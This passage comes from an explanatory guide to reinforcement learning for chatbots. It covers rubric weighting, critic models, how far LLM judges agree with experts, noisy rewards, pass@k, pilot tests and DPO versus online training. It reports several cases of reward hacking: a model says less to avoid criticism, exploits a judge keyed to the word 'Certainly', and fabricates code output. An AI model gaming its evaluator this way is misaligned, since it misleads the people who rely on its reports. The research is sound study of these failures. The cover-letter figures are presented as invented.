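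The weights can also be improved. A criterion that almost every answer meets gives little information about which answer is best. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from exam design. It estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures instead of adding up assigned points. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold if, say, friendlier letters are also less precise.

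Rubrics tend to reward an answer for what it includes. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 9 percent to errors or unwanted content. They trained a model on medical questions, using a strong judge to score its answers against a rubric. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78 percent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A better judge can't fix this, because the judge was applying the rubric correctly.

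### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

Checking every criterion takes a lot of work when an answer contains dozens of claims, and is impossible when a program has endless possible inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to identify a likely fault in the answer. An external validator then checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the answer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

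The method relies on the fact that an answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If Rᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, then

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ = min(R₁, R₂, … , Rₙ).

A perfect critic would therefore need only one check. Suppose a biography contains 27 facts, three of them wrong. Checking one fact at random finds an error 11 percent of the time. If a critic points to a real error half the time, checking the one fact it picks raises that to 50 percent.

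Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies, using Wikipedia to check facts. The figures are for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
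| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Using the critic took 5.7 times fewer checks than checking every fact, and the model made fewer errors, although it stated slightly fewer correct facts. The gain was smaller on programming benchmarks. The base model averaged 50.8. Training with the critic raised the average to 53.2 using 9 percent of the training problems, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3.

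The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in a biography experiment with a smaller model, the share of correct facts stayed about the same, but the number of correct facts fell from 21.6 to 17.8 because the model had learned to avoid criticism by saying less. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the model did slightly worse than with no training. The method therefore suits tasks where somebody can confirm a suspected fault, such as a false claim in a cover letter. It is less useful for judging whether the letter is persuasive.

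### How well model judges agree with experts

A model judge is a language model that receives an answer and instructions for assessing it, then writes a verdict. It needs no training data, and the developer can change its standards by rewriting the instructions. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so developers often run each comparison in both orders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) states that judges also favour their own writing, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

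Measured agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a security expert who graded the work without seeing them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people on 89 percent of 664 rubric items, though those people were two of the paper's authors. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with legal experts on 79 percent of items.

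Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. The legal judge's kappa of 0.59 means that its agreement was 59 percent of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends on the kind of criterion as well as the judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on the same questions under different rubrics. When the criterion was checkable, agreement between the judges and the people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. Under two subjective rubrics, it was 58 and 66 percent as high.

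Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89 percent of the time but matched the human labels only 74 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. A much older model trained on such labels matched the human labels better than either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

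Extra judges therefore add less than the same number of independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's measurement, in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes. They also describe AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones. This imbalance affects training, but a single agreement figure would hide it.

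### What random errors do

Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones, and its mistakes are random. Good answers then earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.8. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference J:

J = share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed.

If J is positive, training favours good answers, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

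If 5 percent of answers are good, only 32 percent of those this judge passes are good. Good answers still earn more on average, but GRPO slows down by more than the drop from 1 to 0.8 suggests, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which wrongly accepted answers make much larger on hard prompts. With large groups, the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is as follows.

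| Good answers | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with the 90/10 judge | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 26% |

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors change only the speed of learning, and that the model eventually gets as good as it would with a perfect judge. The prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If 5 percent of answers are good at the start and β is 0.25, a perfect judge leads to 74 percent good answers and the 90/10 judge to 56 percent, however long training lasts.

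Some models can still learn when many of the rewards are wrong. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, a Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. Gupta and Joshi, who review this work, also report that wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections at the same J.

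### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The rate of random errors stays the same during training, but a model can learn to produce a feature that fools the judge. Suppose an otherwise accurate judge passes every answer containing "Certainly". If only 1 percent of bad answers contain the word at first, the judge looks excellent. Once the model begins every answer with it, the judge passes every answer, good or bad, so J is zero.

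Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of judging errors on arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the judge passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent with a perfect judge. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1 percent, because the model wrote imitation code and made up the code's output.

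Wrongly rejecting answers with a certain feature was less harmful. When the judge rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. In the experiment this only delayed learning, but a chatbot that answered in Chinese would be of little use to most English speakers.

### Scoring steps or outcomes

A judge can score the finished answer or each step. If only the answer is scored, a solution that gets it right through two cancelling mistakes receives full marks, and a good solution with a slip in the last line receives nothing. A process reward model scores every step. To train one, developers have people label steps as correct or incorrect, or they restart the chatbot from each step and count how often it succeeds.

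The developer then has to choose how to combine the step scores. If every step scores 0.9, adding them gives a ten-step solution 9 and a five-step solution 4.5, which rewards padding. Multiplying them gives 0.35 and 0.59 respectively, which penalises careful work. Using the average or the lowest score avoids both problems, but the average can stay high despite one fatal error.

Scoring each step also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, the judge and the human graders agreed on which step a criterion belonged to only 81 percent of the time, less often than they agreed on whether the answer met the criterion. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against a process reward model, and 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the trained model's answers, because it had partly learned to write steps that looked right.

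Gupta and Joshi describe a useful compromise by Agrawal and colleagues, who score outcomes whenever at least one answer in a GRPO group is correct and use the process reward model only when every answer fails. Outcome scores can't distinguish between answers that all fail, so even imperfect step scores add information. Limiting step scores to these groups also gives the model being trained less opportunity to exploit them.

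For most chatbot tasks, it makes sense to start with outcome scores and add step scores only if successes are rare or episodes are long. A maths tutor is an exception because the pupil reads the steps, so a correct answer with a wrong explanation is a bad result. In a conversation, each message is a step, and its score has to reflect the turns that follow, as in the cover-letter example.

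## Testing the judge and the model before training

A task can meet all three usual conditions and still be a poor candidate for reinforcement learning. Training makes an answer more likely only after the model has written it and the judge has rewarded it. The fourth condition is therefore that either the model already succeeds some of the time or the reward gives credit for partial progress.

### When the model almost never succeeds

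Clay and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple task, in which language models had to produce a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They used an all-or-nothing reward that required the whole line and a graded reward that rose as the answer got closer to it. The figures measure how often each model produced the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After graded reward |
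|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, so the table alone doesn't prove that the starting rate decided the outcome. But Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B until it gave the quotation 14 percent of the time, and the all-or-nothing reward then raised that rate to 98.7 percent.

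GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁸,

which is about 25 percent for Qwen2-7B and 4 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. The larger model gets something to learn from in one group out of four, and the smaller one in about one out of 26. Each success also makes the next one more likely, so a small early advantage grows. Even Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before it improved rapidly.

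The graded reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character changes that would turn the answer into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer text. An answer that stops after "chocolates" has 32 of the quotation's 68 characters, so it scores 0.47 instead of 0. This lets the model improve in small steps. But near misses score almost 1, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned to give the exact wording less reliably with the graded reward than with the strict one.

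No starting success rate guarantees that training will work. On one problem from the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.9 percent to only 10.2 percent with an all-or-nothing reward, but to 92.2 percent when a judge also gave credit for five intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues trained and tested on that single problem and designed the five steps around its solution. Doing the same for thousands of prompts would be a lot of work. The researchers also tried the graded reward on a copy of the model they had trained to avoid the right answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer could earn, but it never solved the problem.

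### How much a pass-or-fail reward can tell

Information theory gives another way to see why rare successes slow learning. If a share p of answers pass, one verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The table compares this with the chance that a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures, as GRPO requires.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of eight with both results |
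|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 3.5% | 0.22 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |

At a success rate of 1 percent, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, but only one answer in a hundred succeeds. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right are as uninformative as those it nearly always gets wrong. The values in the table are maximums, because a judge that makes mistakes provides less information.

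### Whether training widens what a model can solve

Training that depends on answers the model already produces may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

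| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training greatly improved the model's chances of solving a problem in one try but slightly reduced its chances in 256 tries. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24.

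The average success rate can rise while pass@k falls if training makes some problems easier and others harder. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.01 percent. Pass@1 rises from 25.5 to 45 percent. But the chance of solving the second problem within 256 tries falls from 92 to 2.5 percent, so pass@256 for the pair falls from 96 to 51 percent.

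Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. The proof assumes that the model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, that training cannot create new ones, and that each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems. Making one strategy more likely then makes another less likely, so the model gets worse at some problem. If one strategy works best on every problem, nothing has to get worse. The two sides disagree partly about whether training can create new strategies.

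One reply is that some of the reported losses come from how researchers measured them. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models and found no statistically reliable reversal in any of them after correcting for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6 percent of one base model's answers and 12.2 percent of its trained version's. The grader marked these unfinished answers wrong, which hid a reversal that appeared at 32,000 tokens.

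Yang's more careful tests partly support Yue and colleagues. On 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 samples, but two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss within 128 samples. In a separate experiment, four versions trained with GRPO fell behind their base model at about 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096.

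The loss came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Most hard problems became easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved the first problem in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the second.

Other researchers argue that training can make new problems solvable by improving the steps involved. If a model gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time, it completes all five only 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70 percent lets it complete all five 17 percent of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the base models had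 failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became solvable at least one time in eight. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the base model gets. A model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) built small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what data each model had seen. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, improved pass@128 on those problems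 and on longer ones. In a related experiment, the models could learn to handle a new kind of setting if it made up at least 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1 percent.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with GRPO. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The models may have learned new methods from the teacher's solutions, then learned to use them reliably through reinforcement learning.

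Together, these results suggest that an all-or-nothing reward mostly makes a model more reliable, and lets it solve new problems only when the training problems are just within its reach. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles. For a chatbot, better reliability is often enough, because a user usually sees one answer, not 256.

### Measuring the success rate

A developer can start a pilot by collecting about 100 realistic prompts and sampling 16 answers to each, using the settings planned for training. A verifier or an expert then marks each answer as good or bad.

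The developer should record the success rate for each prompt, because the average can mislead. An average of 20 percent could mean that the model succeeds 20 percent of the time on every prompt, in which case 83 percent of groups of eight answers will contain both good and bad ones. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on a fifth of the prompts and always fails on the rest, in which case no group will. Sixteen failures in a row don't show that the model can never succeed on a prompt, since the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent. For larger samples, Wang and colleagues use the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 3/n after n failures and no successes, or 2.3 percent after 128 failures.

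Some failures aren't caused by a lack of ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that much of a small model's early improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. A clearer prompt or a longer token limit may therefore raise the success rate without training.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on prompts where the model fails on one try but succeeds within many, and measuring again as the model improves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can also make the model lose these rare successes, and recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. A developer who keeps the pilot's results can compare them with the trained model's results later.

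If successes are too rare, the simplest remedy is to sample more answers. If a prompt's success rate is 0.5 percent, taking 64 samples instead of eight gives a 27 percent chance of at least one success. Another remedy is to give partial credit, as Clay and colleagues did.

A third remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model partial human solutions to problems that it solved less than 25 percent of the time. The model used these hints to write its own solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on correct ones. Reinforcement learning then produced better results than when it started from the original model. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions worked much worse.

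Too much fine-tuning can make reinforcement learning less effective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared a model fine-tuned for two passes through its examples with one fine-tuned for 32. The model fine-tuned for 32 passes scored slightly higher on a mathematics test (15.8 percent against 15.2), but its answers varied less and it gained less from reinforcement learning afterwards. A developer who fine-tunes first should therefore measure success over several samples again after fine-tuning, as well as accuracy on one.

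### Comparing the judge with experts

The next test uses pairs of answers that the model wrote to the same prompt, because those are the answers GRPO will compare. Two experts independently choose the better answer in each of about 200 pairs, and the judge does the same.

The experts' agreement with each other is the standard for the judge. Suppose each expert picks the truly better answer with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

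agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If two experts are each right with probability a, their errors are independent, and they agree on 80 percent of pairs, then a is about 0.89. A judge with accuracy j, whose errors are also independent, agrees with an expert with probability ja + (1 − j)(1 − a), so 74 percent agreement would mean that the judge is right about 81 percent of the time. That estimate is too high if the experts and the judge share a mistake, such as trusting fluent writing.

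The developer should also read the pairs where both experts disagree with the judge. If the judge chose the longer answer in 30 of 40 such pairs, it probably favours length, and training would make the answers longer.

### Letting the judge choose

Finding the best of many answers is harder than judging pairs, so the developer tests it separately with best-of-n. The model writes n answers, and the judge scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. Experts then compare the judge's pick with another of the answers, chosen at random, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the judge's pick only half the time, the judge is no better than choosing at random.

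Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers without changing the model, and the KL divergence measures the size of this change. Let u be the share of possible answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, while an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that the judge picks:

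KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since the average of log u among those picks is −1/n.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |

The formula assumes that no two answers get the same score. Ties, which are common with pass-or-fail scores, make the divergence smaller.

The developer can use this number to compare the pilot with the planned training. A judge that works well with 16 samples has been tested only at a divergence of about 1.84. If training will move the model to a divergence of 10, the pilot gives little evidence of how well the judge will work in the later stages. Repeating the pilot with 64 samples would show whether experts still like the judge's picks when selection is stricter.

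Comparing best-of-n with pass@k also helps show whether the judge or the model is the problem. As Yue and colleagues point out, pass@k counts a success even if a judge would not have picked it. If pass@16 is 90 percent but the judge's pick is good only 35 percent of the time, the judge needs improvement. If pass@16 is 5 percent, even a perfect judge would rarely have a good answer to choose.

### The cover-letter assistant

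The following results are invented. A developer collects 100 cover letters and runs 16 complete conversations about each with realistic simulated users. Recruiters then decide whether each of the 1,600 finished letters is ready to send. At one minute per letter, the judging takes about 27 hours.

They approve 480 letters, or 30 percent. For 12 of the original letters, none of the 16 attempts succeeds, and for eight, all of them do. The other 80 have both successes and failures, with an average success rate of 27.5 percent. If all 80 had exactly that rate, about 92 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain both good and bad results. The true share is somewhat lower because the rates vary, but it still gives the model plenty to learn from.

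Two recruiters agree with each other on 80 percent of 200 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 74 percent. In the best-of-16 test, the recruiters prefer the judge's pick to a random alternative for 70 of the 100 letters, a majority unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's pick is ready to send for 61 letters. A random pick would be ready for about 30, and a perfect judge's pick would be ready for 88.

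These results justify a short training run on the 80 letters with mixed outcomes. The developer should not stop it after 20 steps just because nothing has improved, since Qwen2-7B needed about 40 steps in the experiment by Clay and colleagues. The pilot also shows that a better judge could add more. Before training, the developer should repeat some of the conversations with real users.

### Career advice

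Suppose the chatbot advises people on whether to change careers, and good advice means that they are more satisfied five years later. Nobody can mark the pilot's sampled answers as good or bad, so there is no way to tell whether the success rate is 5 percent or 80 percent.

The developer could ask career counsellors to judge the advice immediately instead. Suppose two counsellors agree on 56 of 100 pairs. Random choices would give about 50, with a standard error of 5, so this is weak evidence that they share any standard. Suppose also that a model judge agrees with them on 54 pairs, and that they prefer its best-of-16 pick in 52 of 100 comparisons. None of these results gives the developer a reason to train. Even agreement on 90 pairs would show only that the counsellors liked the same advice, not that people benefited from following it.

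Waiting for the real outcomes would not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning requires scores for thousands of answers, many of them from versions of the chatbot that don't exist until training is under way. A trial would take five years and compare only two versions. If better advice raised the share of satisfied people from 50 to 55 percent, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

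The developer could still train the chatbot on parts of the task that experts can check now, such as explaining a notice period or pension rule from a document the user supplies. That would need its own pilot, and a good result would not show that the chatbot gives good advice about changing careers.

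## Choosing between fixed preference data and freshly scored answers

Suppose recruiters have marked the better letter in each of 10,000 pairs of shortened cover letters. A developer can train the chatbot directly on those pairs, or use them to train a reward model that scores new letters as the chatbot writes them. Researchers call training on a fixed collection "offline" and training on newly written answers "online."

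The online route usually produces the better chatbot, even though everything its reward model has learned about recruiters comes from the same 10,000 pairs. However, it takes more computation and has more parts that can fail.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on a fact used earlier: under the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives the reward for which a policy π would be the best one:

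r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt.

Every policy therefore has an implied reward model, which gives an answer a high score if the policy writes it more often than the starting model did. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the implied reward into the usual loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))),

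where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.

For example, let β be 1, and suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred letter and halves that of the rejected one. Their ratio grows fourfold, which implies a prediction that recruiters will choose the preferred letter 80 percent of the time. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recruiters' choices. The chatbot writes nothing during training, and no judge is needed after the recruiters have finished.

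### Why both routes should give the same chatbot

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. Each policy that training could produce has an implied reward model, and they assumed that the developer's separate reward model must be one of these.

Fitting the reward model to the recruiters' choices picks the candidate that best predicts them. DPO uses the same loss on the same choices, so it picks the policy whose implied reward model is that candidate. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward model looks for the best policy under it, which is the same policy DPO finds without training a separate reward model.

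The result holds for any number of comparisons. It assumes that the two lists match, that training finds the best entry in each, and that the list of policies includes the ones the theory requires. The lists may seem to match in practice, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the chatbot.

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, supports the same conclusion. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model's score for a new letter is derived from the old comparisons, so it contains no new information about recruiters.

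### The gap in a controlled experiment

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the gap in an experiment designed to make it unlikely. They used the Reddit summarisation data from OpenAI's 2020 study and open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same roughly 93,000 comparisons.

Both routes also trained with DPO, so only the pairs differed. The offline route used the human comparisons. For the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the preferred and rejected answers. To save computation, the researchers collected these summaries in one batch before training instead of continually generating new ones during training.

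GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online training had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, and the gap stayed about the same when both had only a fraction of the comparisons. Online training still did better when both started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

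The online model could have been exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, so another test measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. An online round improved the offline model on this measure too.

### Explanations that fall short

A popular explanation is that a model learns more from its own answers because they show its current mistakes. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers from the chatbot.

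Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the model close to its starting point. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose the starting model gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, and people have only compared A with B. DPO can fit their preference for A with a policy that gives C 90 percent of the time, A 10 percent and B almost never, because no comparison includes C. Online training measures the KL penalty on the model's own answers, so it would penalise the model for giving C so often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a similar result, a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods need comparisons covering the whole range of answers, while online methods need only partial coverage.

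This probably contributes to the gap, but it can't be the whole cause, because adding a KL penalty measured on fresh answers to DPO doesn't fully close it. In the summarisation experiment, both routes also limited drift with the same built-in term.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether extra pairs make the best policy easier to find, even when the original pairs are enough to determine it. They had the model summarise additional posts, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs, but the win rate barely changed.

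Reward models might also make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. An online round still improved the model that had finished offline DPO, but online training from the starting model now only matched offline DPO instead of beating it. This suggests that part of the original gap arose because other models had written many of the fixed answers, which supports the first explanation more than they allow.

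The remaining alternative explanation is that separate reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. In the experiment, a separate reward model was better than DPO's implied one at picking the best of many new summaries. But it was also better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs similar to the training pairs. Unfamiliarity can't explain that second difference, since both models had learned from the same comparisons.

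### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues found the most support for an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which is how much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one. They illustrate the gap with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a modest set of comparisons between successful and failed routes can teach that rule. Walking the maze, however, requires knowing the right direction at every junction, and learning those directions directly from comparisons requires examples that cover every junction.

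Once a computer has the rule, it can try routes and work out the directions. This extra work shows what the rule implies but adds no information about what people want, so the data processing inequality still holds.

With a limited set of comparisons, the direct method may produce a policy that follows good routes where it has examples and turns at random elsewhere. This policy fits the data, but it isn't the best policy under any simple rule for judging routes. The online method would never produce it, because it first learns a simple judge and is then limited to policies that are best under simple judges. This leaves fewer candidate policies, so the online method needs less data to select one.

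This seems to contradict the theorem, in which the two lists are equally long. It happens because neural networks tend to find simple rules first and need fewer examples to learn them. The reward model could in principle represent any entry on its list, but training steers it towards the simple ones. Swamy and colleagues proved that, again under ideal conditions, DPO would give the same result if restricted to policies that are best for simple judges. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction other than training the reward model first.

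The summarisation data fit the assumption that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

### Two tests that remove the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create that condition in two ways.

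Researchers first made the writing task easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the better summary in each pair, and judged the final results on 6,000 posts. A round of online training raised the offline model's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

They then made the judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. To predict this score, a judge would have to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. An online round brought no improvement. The offline model still had room to improve, because a second pass through the fixed data raised its score slightly.

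The two-word result suggests that length matters even within a single answer. A long answer requires many choices that fit together, while a judge can still assess the finished text as a whole. The ROUGE-L result suggests length alone isn't enough, because those summaries were of normal length. Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to be larger in conversations and other tasks that require planning, but they did not test any such tasks.

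The results of both tests could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, so any method might gain only a point. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may just have been inaccurate, which would remove the benefit of online training under most of the rival explanations too.

The evidence comes from one kind of task and from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, evaluated mainly by GPT-4o. The explanation is also hard to refute by varying the amount of data. It predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, so when the gap stayed constant, Swamy and colleagues could reply that the dataset was still too small.

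### Other reasons a reward model may judge better

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's implied reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This is the most direct challenge to the explanation that the model is less accurate because it has to learn both, which would make it do badly on tasks where writing is much harder than recognising. To score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one, a policy may need to raise the probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is 2.7 when δ equals β. A model that used to produce a correct answer once in a billion tries could therefore learn to judge answers perfectly while still producing a correct one less than three times in a billion.

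An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The implied reward model told correct routes from wrong ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0 percent, but the same neural network never produced a correct route.

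Razin and colleagues attribute the usual difference in accuracy between separate and implied reward models to wording. In one experiment, they trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both were perfect on the original answers, but when the answers were paraphrased, only the separate model stayed perfect, and the implied one was right about 2 percent of the time. Training the implied model to raise the probability of one sentence can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, whereas the separate model scores an internal representation that captures some of the meaning. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the implied model did as well as the separate one or better.

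This weakens one step in Swamy and colleagues' explanation but does not refute the rest. A separate reward model can still score answers more accurately, and optimising against it can still be worthwhile, but the reason may be how each model represents text.

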